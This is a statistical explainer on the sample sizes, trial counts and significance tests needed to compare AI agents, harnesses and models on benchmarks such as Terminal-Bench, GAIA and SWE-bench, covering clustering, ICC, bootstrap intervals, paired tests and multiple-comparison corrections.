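The paper's summary figure of 39 to 113 trials per arm covers the widest gap between harnesses on each model. It is probably too low, because the widest of several observed gaps tends to overstate the true difference. It also doesn't apply to the closer pairs. Even 52 trials per arm reliably detect only gaps of about 0.006 or more, so most of the harness comparisons in this unusually large experiment still had too few trials. The researchers advise planning a comparison around the smallest difference that would change a decision, which seems right. A team that would choose the cheaper of two harnesses unless the other were 0.01 better needs about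 18 trials per arm, not 2,000.

Other kinds of agent research need similar numbers of repeated runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods that improve an agent's harness automatically. A quarter of the margins reported in nine papers on such methods were 1.2 points or less. To detect a 1.2-point margin with 80% power, a researcher would have to repeat each method 33 times on SpreadsheetBench and 181 times on Terminal-Bench v2.1. The median margin of 3.4 points would require 5 and 23 repeats, respectively.

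### A better model that often loses

An experiment that can't separate two agents may still detect other differences, and this one detects the change of model. Across the three harnesses, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.7471 and GLM-5.3 Flash averaged 0.7380. The difference of 0.0091 is 7.1 standard errors, with a 95% interval of 0.0066 to 0.0115.

Yet if a team tried each model once, the smaller one would win 28% of the time. The difference between two single trials has a standard deviation of about 0.0104 × √2 = 0.0147, and the difference between the averages, 0.0091, is only 0.6 of that. The averages come from 144 and 150 trials, so the standard error of their difference is 0.0013. The improvement is about seven times that, which shows that it is real but not that a user would notice it in any one trial.

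The improvement also depended on the harness. The larger model added 0.0152 with pi, 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode, so the smaller model would win a single comparison 15%, 33% and 35% of the time. The gain with pi exceeds each of the other two by about three standard errors, but the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data and treat it as something to test again.

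One small weakness in the design is that the trials of GLM-5.3 Flash took place the day before those of GLM-5.3, so a change at the hosting service could have contributed to the difference. The broad survey had tested both models on the same day and found a gain of 0.0075. That is some reassurance, but with eight trials of one model and nine of the other, the gain was only 1.7 standard errors.

A bigger caveat is that the agents checked their progress on flights from 2006 and the hidden test flights came from the same year, so more trials would not have shown how the results change on flights from another year. When the researchers retrained the programs and scored them on a million flights from 2007, the average gain over the starting program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 programs that kept to the rules did worse than the starting program. The standard deviation between trials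 fell less, to 0.0060, so the noise was now about two thirds of the gain. The larger model's advantage shrank to 0.0027, which was still 3.8 standard errors, but a new comparison would need about 82 trials per arm to detect it.

### Picking a good program takes fewer trials

Often the team just wants a good program and doesn't need to know which agent is better. It can then run the agent several times, discard any program that breaks the rules, and keep the one that scores best on the flights available for checking. The table shows how programs chosen this way scored on the hidden 2006 flights.

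| Attempts | Weak result (5th percentile) | Median | Strong result (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7409 | 0.7526 | 0.7645 |
| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

Three attempts raise the median by 0.0081 (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), and ten raise it by 0.0136. Most of the benefit is protection against an unlucky result. Going from one attempt to ten improves the weak result by 0.0240 and the strong result by only 0.0076.

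Three attempts are enough here because the team is choosing between finished programs, which it can score almost exactly. Within a configuration, programs ranked nearly the same on the checking data as on the hidden flights. The variation between trials that makes agents hard to compare also gives the team different programs to choose from. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is typically 0.82 standard deviations above a single attempt, or 0.0088 here. But to rank two agents, the team has to estimate the average score of all the programs each agent might produce, and three programs give only a rough estimate of that average, however exactly the team scores them.

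Taking the best of several attempts can work about as well as using a better model. The best of three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash had a median of 0.7473, compared with 0.7482 for a single attempt with GLM-5.3. At list prices, without discounts for cached input, the three attempts cost about $1.90 and the single attempt about $9.50.

As with pass@k, extra attempts help only if the team can tell which results are good. The benefit shrank on the 2007 flights, where the best of three beat a single attempt by only 0.0022. The researchers devised this selection rule after scoring the trials, so a new test would be stronger evidence.

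### Ten percent of a pass rate

Whether an experiment can detect a ten percent difference depends first on what the ten percent is measured against. In the flight study, 10% of the average AUC is 0.074, more than any rule-abiding program gained over the starting program. But 10% of the average gain is only 0.0026, and detecting that would take about 270 trials per arm.

Take the more common case of an agent that passes a task about half the time. A team gives each of two configurations ten trials on it. With a single task, only run-to-run noise counts, so the standard error of the delta is:

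√(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) = 0.224, or about 22 percentage points

A difference of 10 points is one extra pass in ten trials, or less than half a standard error. Two identical configurations would differ by at least that much 82% of the time. If the true pass rates are 60% and 50%, the worse configuration still gets more passes in 25% of experiments, and the two tie in another 16%. The chance of a significant result is about 7%. Pairing the trials can't help, because the third trial of one configuration has no connection to the third trial of the other.

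For 80% power, the real difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. With pass rates of 50% and 60%, this gives:

n = 2.8² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.1² = 384 trials per arm

The number of trials needed depends slightly on the approximation used. The table in *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives 389 per arm, so "about 390" is a fair summary. If "ten percent" means a relative improvement, from 50% to 55%, the number rises to about 1,560. Larger differences need far fewer trials. In the same table, detecting 50% against 70% takes 95 per arm, and 50% against 90% takes 21.

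With only ten trials per arm, even the standard error is unreliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations and found that the usual error bars were too narrow. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. If an agent passes all ten trials, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 72% to 100%.

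Fisher's exact test compares two small arms without the approximation, by counting the possible ways to divide the passes and failures between them. If one configuration passes all ten of its trials, the other must fail at least five of its ten for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

Partial credit can reduce the noise, but a lot may remain. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office work in ordinary business software and gave points for each correct step. On one task, which involved handling an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three trials, even though the researchers had reset the software to the same state before each one. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.35. If that were the true value, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 190 trials per arm. But three trials are far too few to estimate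 it well, and Shi and colleagues chose this task to illustrate how much scores can vary, so this much variation may not be typical.

### Ten percent of the cost

For cost, tokens or time, the formula for the number of trials is the same, with the standard deviation and the difference both given as percentages of the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, detecting a 10% difference takes 15.68 × (50/10)² = 392 trials, almost the same as for the pass rate. The last column shows the smallest difference that ten trials per arm can detect with 80% power.

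| Standard deviation (share of the mean) | Trials per arm to detect a 10% difference | Detectable with ten trials per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 6% |
| 10% | 16 | 13% |
| 20% | 63 | 25% |
| 30% | 142 | 38% |
| 50% | 392 | 63% |

A t-test adds one or two trials to the smallest of these numbers.

In measurements of coding agents, the standard deviation of cost falls toward the bottom of this table. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran 2,700 trials of the model Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 15 trials for each combination of task, prompt and reasoning effort. Within a combination, cost typically varied by a factor of 1.34 up or down, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30% of the mean.

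Other studies report the ratio between the costs of the most expensive and cheapest trials. If costs are roughly log-normal, the expected-range factors used for control charts convert these ratios into standard deviations. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified task. The most expensive of the four trials typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 35%. In the flight study's broad survey, the typical ratio was 2.2 with only three trials, which implies about 50%. The range from 63 to 392 trials per arm therefore covers most of the published cases, though the lower end looks optimistic.

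Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared token use on tidy and messy versions of the same software, with ten trials per version of each task. The highest input-token count among the ten trials was typically about 2.5 times the lowest, which again implies a standard deviation of about 30%. They caution that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise. With that standard deviation and ten trials per version, the difference has a standard error of about 13%, so two identical versions would differ in token use by 10% or more about 45% of the time. In a study with many tasks, some differences of this size are bound to appear by chance.

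### When ten percent is readable

A 10% difference on one task can be detected if the agent does nearly the same thing every time. If the standard deviation is 5% of the mean, about five trials per arm are enough. How much results vary depends partly on what success requires. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six research problems. Gains from ordinary engineering, such as switching to a stronger base model, varied little between trials. But on the PFDelta problem, a large gain depended on a non-obvious way to restate the training objective, which the agent found in only two of the four trials. The average of a few trials on such a task mostly reflects how many of them happened to include the discovery.

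Running many trials also makes the difference visible, and the trials can be spread across tasks if the question is about overall performance. On the 500 tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used, a gap of 10 points would stand out even between two single runs, because each run contains 500 trials.

A deterministic result needs no repetition, but a few equal scores don't prove that a result is deterministic. On another SaaS-Bench task, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 three times in a row, and Shi and colleagues suggest that it fails the same way every time. That may be right, but an agent that scored 0.10 in only 40% of its trials would still do so three times in a row about 6% of the time. On the same task, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

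When an agent passes a task almost every time, its results vary little between runs, but a small comparison can still miss a ten-point drop. In Smékal's experiment, the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time. Detecting a drop from 98% to 88% on one of them would take about 100 trials per arm, because the weaker arm would fail too rarely for a small sample to show it.

A prompt that is 10% shorter is 10% shorter in every trial, so its tokens only need to be counted once. The cost of the whole task still varies randomly between trials and may even rise. When Smékal cut a detailed specification down to a short user story, the average cost rose by 29.7%, and on one of the five tasks it rose by 115%. With a standard deviation of 30%, a few trials per arm would be enough to detect an increase that large.

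## Why pooled trials are not independent: the Terminal-Bench leaderboard

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks in a command-line terminal and uses a script to check the results. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and its public leaderboard ranks agents after at least five trials of each, or at least 445 trials per agent. These trials are not independent, because an agent that has failed a task once will probably fail it again, so repeats add less information than new tasks would.

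In 2026 an analyst used the public trial records of 26 agents to check which differences on the leaderboard were larger than chance would explain. Of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 24 were too close to separate, and the agents in places 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%. Most of the 325 possible pairs could be separated, but 23% (about 75) showed no significant difference after a correction for the number of comparisons. According to the analyst, treating all 52,104 trials as independent would have halved the width of the confidence intervals.

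### Resampling whole tasks

The analyst used a task-clustered bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would change with a different sample of tasks. For two agents, it works like this:

1. For each of the 89 tasks, compute both agents' pass rates and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw 89 tasks at random from the 89, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks come up two or three times, and about 33 don't come up at all. Each drawn task brings all its trials with it.
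3. Average the differences over the 89 draws.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and sort the averages. Cutting off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% leaves a 95% confidence interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant. For a plain average, this method gives nearly the same result as Miller's clustered standard errors.

The procedure doesn't need to reshuffle the trials within a task, because each task's observed pass rate already contains run-to-run noise. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (Indeed, 2026) describes a test of this with 2,000 simulated experiments, each with 200 questions, five runs per question and a true accuracy of 70%. Resampling whole questions gave intervals that contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Resampling the runs as well made the intervals 31% wider and raised their coverage to 98.9%, because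 it counts the run-to-run noise almost twice. The simulated questions differed little in difficulty, which exaggerates the extra width. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.65, which is more typical of Terminal-Bench, the intervals would be about 4% wider.

Replacing the five answers to each question with the most common one produced intervals that never contained the true accuracy. A majority vote is a different system from a single answer and has a different accuracy. If single answers to a yes/no question are right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time.

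In the same simulations, dividing the standard deviation of the per-task deltas by the square root of the number of tasks worked as well as the bootstrap. The bootstrap is more useful for skewed measures such as cost, and for statistics that have no simple formula.

### How much the intervals widen

The design effect is the factor by which repeating tasks increases the variance of an average, compared with the same number of independent trials. With T trials per task, it is:

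design effect = 1 + (T − 1) × ICC

With an ICC of 0, the agent is equally likely to pass every task, and each trial counts as an independent one. With an ICC of 1, every repeat of a task gives the same result, so five trials give no more information than one. The analyst found ICCs of 0.5 to 0.8 on Terminal-Bench. With five trials per task, the design effect is 3.0 to 4.2, so an agent's 445 trials give only as much information as 106 to 148 independent ones. Interval width grows with the square root of the design effect, so the intervals should be 1.7 to 2.0 times as wide as they would be if all the trials were independent. This agrees with the claim that pooling halves the intervals.

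The total of 52,104 trials is harder to explain, because five trials by each of 26 agents on each of 89 tasks would be only 11,570. In February 2026, the developer simonw counted 10,947 trials from 27 submissions (*Terminal Bench 2.0*, 2026). If the 52,104 trials were spread evenly, there would be about 22.5 per agent and task, and the correct intervals would be 3.4 to 4.3 times as wide as the pooled ones. Perhaps a few agents had far more trials than the rest.

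The design effect applies to a single agent's score, not to the paired difference between two agents. Wang found that, with one trial per task, the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p × (1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The table applies this rule to two agents that pass about 65% of trials, with an ICC of 0.65.

| Standard error over 89 tasks, five trials each | Trials treated as independent | Tasks treated as units |
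|---|---|---|
| One agent's score | 2.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Difference between two agents | 3.2 points | 3.4 points |

When the pooled calculation is used for the difference, two errors in the standard error nearly cancel. Ignoring the clustering makes it too small, and ignoring the pairing makes it too large. The errors nearly cancel here by coincidence, and would not with other agents or more trials per task.

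With a standard error of 3.4 points, the difference between two agents must be about 6.6 points to be significant. This threshold ranges from 4.4 to 8.2 points over the full range of ICCs. Nine agents within 5 points of each other were therefore hard to separate. If we only want to know which agent is better on these particular 89 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and a 5-point gap is significant.

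### A missing difference is not equality

The analyst called the 23% of pairs without a significant difference "statistically equivalent", but the benchmark may have too few tasks to detect a difference between them. To show that two agents are equivalent, a team needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, the team decides how large a difference it could ignore, say 5 points. It then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points, the team can call the agents equivalent within 5 points. The 90% interval corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the first agent is at least 5 points better and one to rule out that it is at least 5 points worse.

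If two agents on Terminal-Bench differ by 2 points with a standard error of 3.4, the 90% interval runs from −3.5 to +7.5 points, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence within 5 points. Even two agents with the same score could not be shown to be equivalent, because their interval would be ±5.5 points. For an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal agents are within 5 points, the benchmark would need about 340 tasks with five trials each.

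In a very large experiment, two agents can be significantly different statistically but equivalent in practice. A difference of 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.5 is almost certainly real, but it is too small to matter to a team that ignores anything below 5 points.

### Harness or model

The analyst also concluded that teams should worry less about which top agent they choose and more about which harness. Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four harnesses, and Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differed by 22 points between two. The top agents were only a few points apart.

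This comparison tends to exaggerate the effect of the harness. Neighbours in a ranking of 26 agents are close by construction, while the span across four harnesses is the gap between the best and the worst. With the standard error estimated above, the scores of four equally good harnesses would typically span about 5 points. Noise could therefore explain Gemini 3 Pro's 4-point span, but not the much larger spans of the two Claude models.

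The 2.0 data included no harness that ran several models, so the analyst couldn't measure the model's effect separately. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 allows a rough comparison because it lists six models both in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness, and in the model developer's own tool. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 0.4 to 8.1 points, with an average of 4.1. Within Terminus 2, pairs of models differed by 6.4 points on average and by up to 14.3. In this comparison, the model had a somewhat larger effect than the harness.

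Picking the best of several harnesses also raises a model's score partly by luck. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, which takes its data from the official 2.0 leaderboard, charts every submission but lists only the best-scoring harness for each model. If a model had four equally good harnesses, run-to-run noise alone would raise its listed score by about 1.4 points, an advantage that a model with only one submission doesn't get.

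### Unequal numbers of trials

The number of trials in the leaderboard data varied widely from task to task, so the analyst computed a pass rate for each task and weighted all tasks equally. An invented example with two tasks shows why equal weighting matters.

| Agent | Easy task | Hard task | All trials pooled | Tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 50% |
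| New | 5 of 5 (100%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 70% |

The new agent is 20 points better on both tasks, but its pooled score is 16 points lower because most of its trials were on the hard task. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can't happen if both agents have the same number of trials on each task, but crashes and repeated submissions can easily make the numbers unequal.

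The drawback of equal weights is that a task with two noisy trials counts as much as one with fifty. They are still a good default, because a task's importance doesn't depend on its number of trials. A team with a reason to choose other weights can do so. For example, the evaluation group METR gives less weight to tasks that belong to large families of similar tasks. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

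### What the intraclass correlation measures

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants at three levels of difficulty. They also ran eight configurations 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents.

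To compute the ICC, they average the trials of each question and take the variance of these averages as the between-task variance. For the within-task variance, they average the variance among trials of one question over all questions. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. (The abstract gives 0.71 as the upper end for FRAMES, but GPT-4o with search reached 0.735.)

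With 64 trials per question, ignoring the clustering would seriously understate the uncertainty. The paper gives a standard-error formula that treats all trials as independent, which would produce a 95% interval of ±1.3 points for GPT-5 on GAIA's middle level. The interval in the results is ±9.3 points, about seven times as wide, as the design effect predicts for an ICC of 0.745.

The researchers report that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 trials per question on the two easier levels of GAIA and after about 32 on the hardest. Much of the reason so many trials seem necessary is their formula. An average over a few trials still contains run-to-run noise, so the variance of the averages is too large by the within-task variance divided by T, the number of trials per question. The table shows how much of the GPT-4o results on the hardest level this bias explains.

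| Trials per question | Reported ICC | ICC expected from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Wang gives a correction that subtracts the excess, which lets a team estimate the ICC from a few trials per task if it has enough tasks. The hardest level of GAIA has only 26 questions, so an ICC estimated from it remains uncertain no matter how many trials each question gets.

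### Does a better agent need a higher ICC?

Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC also rises. On the hardest level of GAIA, accuracy rose from 6.6% with GPT-4o to 44.2% with GPT-5, and the ICC doubled from 0.30 to 0.63. They take this as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent. Yet the within-task variance also doubled, from 0.044 to 0.094. The chance that two trials of the same question disagree is twice this variance for pass/fail scores, so it rose from about 9% to 19%. GPT-4o was more consistent because it nearly always failed. The ICC still rose with GPT-5 because it solved some questions regularly and others hardly ever, which increased the between-task variance even more than the within-task variance.

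On FRAMES, by contrast, accuracy rose from 63.5% for GPT-4o with search to 77.3% for GPT-5 with search, but the ICC fell from 0.74 to 0.50. By the researchers' rule, the 13.8-point gain isn't trustworthy. On these 50 questions, however, the gain is about 20 standard errors, so it is certainly real for them. For similar questions in general, it is about 1.9 standard errors without pairing, and pairing would probably increase that. The remaining doubt comes from having only 50 questions, not from the fall in the ICC.

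The ICC can change with the choice of tasks even when the agent stays the same. If an agent passes each of ten tasks half the time, the ICC is zero. Adding ten tasks that it always fails raises the ICC to 0.33, though the agent is no more consistent on the original ten. Indeed also cautions that the ICC is a ratio of variances, not a direct measure of consistency.

The ICC works as a tiebreaker between two agents with the same pass rate on the same tasks. The total variance of pass/fail scores depends only on the pass rate, so the agent with the higher ICC must have the lower within-task variance. In other cases, it is clearer to report the within-task variance itself, as the paper also recommends, or the share of repeated trials that disagree.

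### More tasks or more trials

A team that can run 400 trials per arm can spread them over many tasks or repeat a few tasks many times. The table uses the earlier example of a team with a new prompt, where true per-task deltas have a standard deviation of 15 points and the within-task variance is 0.2 in each arm.

| Tasks | Trials per task and arm | Standard error of the aggregate delta (points) |
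|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 80 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 1 | 3.2 |

Run-to-run noise contributes 3.2 points in every row, because it depends only on the total number of trials. The rest comes from the choice of tasks and shrinks as the number of tasks grows. So for a fixed number of trials, using more tasks is always at least as good as using fewer, if the new tasks are as relevant as the old ones.

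Spreading the same number of trials over more tasks lowers the standard error less for a comparison than for a single score. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that the standard error of one agent's score is 68% lower with 100 tasks and four trials each than with ten tasks and 40 trials each. Their example has a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. For the aggregate delta in the table, the same change would lower the standard error by 39%.

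Extra trials are worthwhile when a team has no more tasks or when new ones are expensive to write. Wang found that in paired comparisons, run-to-run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. It was about twice as large on the mathematics test MATH500, and about six times as large on SWE-bench Verified between versions of a model from the same training process. Averaging many trials could therefore make the SWE-bench comparison much more precise.

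If preparing a task costs c times as much as one trial in each arm, the most economical number of trials per task is:

T = √(c × (a + b)/D)

As before, a and b are the within-task variances and D is the variance of the true deltas. In the example, (a + b)/D is 0.4/0.0225 = 17.8. The best choice is about eight trials per task if c is 4 and about four if c is 1.

A small pilot can show how much repeated runs will help. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Indeed compared prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Going from one run to five narrowed the interval to 46% of its original width for Qwen 3 8B on mathematics, but only to 97% for Gemma 3 12B. The instruction's effect on Gemma varied greatly between questions, and more runs cannot average out that variation. Indeed suggests starting with three to five runs, which are enough to estimate whether more would help.

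The number of tasks can also be a misleading guide to how well a benchmark compares two agents. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped tasks that agents had saturated, adjusted others, and now has 66. If both agents always solve a task, removing it loses almost no information about which is better, because the gap between their scores and the standard error of that gap grow by nearly the same factor.

### What published error bars mean

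The first entry on Terminal-Bench's 2.1 leaderboard scores 83.4% ± 2.2, but the leaderboard doesn't label the margin. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page describes that version's margins as 95% confidence intervals, and its page for version 4.0, *Agentic Coding*, describes the margins as reflecting run-to-run variance. The 2.1 margins fit both descriptions. With 445 trials and an ICC of 0.6, a 95% interval for run-to-run noise alone would be ±2.2 points. Across all 13 entries, the margins imply ICCs of 0.53 to 0.73, within the range found for version 2.0. An interval that also accounted for the choice of tasks would be about ±6.4 points for the first entry.

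Snorkel AI notes that the top ten intervals on version 2.0 overlap heavily, but still calls the rank order "real". The first two entries scored 84.7% and 84.5%, a gap of about a tenth of a standard error even when the standard error includes only run-to-run noise. Their order could easily change if the runs were repeated.

AI companies and research groups plot different quantities:

- OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives 95% intervals that resample the attempts at each problem but not the problems. OpenAI warns that they can be too narrow for small sets, especially if a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If every attempt passes, resampling can only produce more passes.
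- Epoch AI plots one standard error on either side of the mean. It gives an example of 55% ± 3 points over 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, a test with 198 questions. Run-to-run noise alone would give a standard error below 1 point, so these bars seem to cover the choice of questions too.
- METR resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts, so its intervals cover all three.

Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, adds that Anthropic has labelled error bars as bootstrap sampling "within problems" without giving a confidence level, and that Scale AI has published margins without explaining them. Arawjo recommends 95% intervals because readers tend to treat one-standard-error bars as near certainty. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that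 large about 16% of the time. If their 95% intervals just touch, the figure is about 0.6%.

But even well-labelled error bars can mislead, because two agents tested on the same tasks don't have independent scores. The two agents with pass rates of about 65% need a gap of about 6.6 points to be significantly different on similar tasks. Bars for run-to-run noise alone would be ±2.6 points and would stop overlapping at a gap of 5.2 points, before the difference is significant. Bars that also account for the choice of tasks would be ±8.4 points and would overlap until the gap reached 16.8 points, because they include differences in task difficulty that cancel in the comparison. A leaderboard can avoid both errors by publishing each agent's result on every task, so that readers can compute an interval for the difference.

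## Overall and per-task differences in small test suites

A table of results for every task lets readers check an overall comparison, but it also tempts them to compare two agents one task at a time. In a small suite with a few trials per task, chance can produce most of the differences in such a table.

Suppose two identical configurations each attempt every task five times, with a 50% chance of passing on each attempt. Their pass rates will differ by at least 20 percentage points on about 75% of tasks and by at least 40 points on about 34%. The gaps are smaller on easier or harder tasks, but still common.

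| True pass rate in both arms | At least 20 points apart | At least 40 points | At least 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 34% | 11% |
| 20% or 80% | 68% | 22% | 4% |
| 10% or 90% | 54% | 10% | 1% |

In a suite of 40 tasks of medium difficulty, about 14 would show a gap of 40 points or more, seven in each direction. Someone who looked only at the seven large losses could easily think of a reason for each.

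### A per-task search that found almost nothing

In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 37 physics tasks with simulated laboratory instruments. In one task, the agent measures a superconductor's voltage at many currents and works out its transition temperature. Ten agent configurations attempted each task five times, and a language model graded the results from 0 to 4.

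Two of the comparisons changed only the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Higher effort raised the mean score by 0.09 for GPT-5.1-codex-max and by 0.12 for GPT-5.2-codex. The researchers compared the two settings on each task with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the ten scores and checks whether one setting's scores rank higher. Only one of the 74 tests gave a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large) below 0.05.

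If effort made no difference, 74 tests at the 5% level would give at most 3.7 significant results on average, and one or none about 11% of the time. The expected number is actually lower, because five trials per arm allow only certain p-values. Without tied scores, the test gives a p-value below 0.05 in 3.2% of cases, or about 2.3 times in 74 tests. One significant result is therefore fewer than expected by chance, but not unusually few.

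These tests had little chance of detecting a difference. Even if all five high-effort trials beat all five low-effort trials, the p-value would be 0.008. A simple correction for 74 tests requires a p-value below 0.0007, which is impossible with fewer than seven trials per arm.

The overall comparisons were more informative, with p-values of 0.112 and 0.062. Cai and colleagues fairly call this a "null result with limited power". The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.06 points, so the experiment had 80% power only for a real improvement of about 0.17 points or more. However, both models improved, and if the two results were independent, their combined p-value would be about 0.015. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because both results come from the same 37 tasks, but it still favours a small benefit over none.

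The same suite easily detected a bigger effect. When agents received clean data instead of taking the measurements themselves, the share of analysis criteria they met rose by 26 points (95% interval 24 to 28).

### Paired tests of the average

Paired tests start from one number per task, the per-task delta. For example, deltas of +30, +22, +15, +12, +9, +5, −3 and −8 points on eight tasks average about +10.

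A paired permutation test measures how unusual this average would be if the two configurations were equally good. In that case, each delta could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Eight deltas allow 256 combinations of signs, and in 14 of them the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 14/256, or 0.055. With more tasks, a computer tries several thousand random combinations.

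The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does the same with ranks. It ranks the deltas by size, ignoring their signs, so −3 gets rank 1 and +30 gets rank 8, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative deltas separately. The p-value is again 0.055. The two tests can disagree when one task is extreme. If the last delta were −80 instead of −8, the average would fall to about +1, and the p-value would be 0.96 for the permutation test and 0.25 for the Wilcoxon test. A team can use the permutation test if it cares about the average, or the Wilcoxon test if it wants to know whether tasks tend to improve.

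Neither test can reach the 5% level with fewer than six tasks. With five tasks that all improve, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.063.

McNemar's test is for pass/fail results with one trial per task, and it uses only the tasks that exactly one agent passes. Suppose the first agent alone solves 12 tasks and the second alone solves 8. The test calculates how often 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly. They would do so 50% of the time, so the result is no evidence of a difference. A permutation test on the same data gives the same answer. Repeated trials of a task are not independent, so a team that runs several should average them within each task and use one of the other two tests.

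### What a graded score adds

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 coding agents on 72 tasks in which a simulated user reports a bug and responds to each attempted fix. All the pass rates are multiples of 1/72, which implies that each agent had one session per task. The researchers ran paired permutation tests on all 55 pairs of agents and corrected for the number of tests.

| Score | Pairs of agents separated |
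|---|---|
| Solved in the first turn | 5 of 55 |
| Solved within the turn limit | 5 of 55 |
| Graded by the number of turns | 17 of 55 |

The graded score is (K + 1 − k)/K for a solved task and zero for an unsolved one, where K is the turn limit and k is the number of turns used. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn. With a limit of five turns, an agent scores 1 for solving the task in one turn, 0.6 in three and 0.2 in five.

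Pass/fail scores don't capture these differences. With one trial per task, an agent needs a net lead of at least six tasks for an exact McNemar test to reach significance, even before any correction. In 22 of the 55 pairs, the final pass counts differ by fewer than six tasks, so the test could not have found a significant difference, whichever tasks each agent passed.

Cut-offs can also make small differences look large. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, the programmer Dan Luu criticises a benchmark that fails any solution at least twice as long as the reference. One model's 121-line solution passed against a 61-line reference, but would have failed with one more line.

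But the graded score in UserSWE also depends on how many turns an agent needs. GPT-6-Astra solved 81.9% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 solved 80.6%, yet Opus scored higher on the graded measure, 0.640 to 0.561, because it needed fewer turns. A team that doesn't mind longer conversations has no reason to prefer the graded score just because it separates more agents.

### Corrections for many tests

If a team runs 20 independent tests on identical agents, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections find more real differences. The table applies all three corrections to five p-values.

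| P-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Holm's procedure goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, comparing each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests left. It stops at the first p-value above its limit. Benjamini–Hochberg compares each p-value with 0.05 times its rank, divided by the total number of tests. It finds the largest p-value within its limit and treats that one and all smaller ones as significant.

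Benjamini–Hochberg's extra findings come with a weaker guarantee than Holm's. Holm keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the average share of false findings among those reported at 5% or less, provided the tests are independent or positively related. Wu and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg, so about one of their 17 separated pairs could be false. The method works well for listing tasks to examine, but Holm is safer for a claim that will stand on its own.

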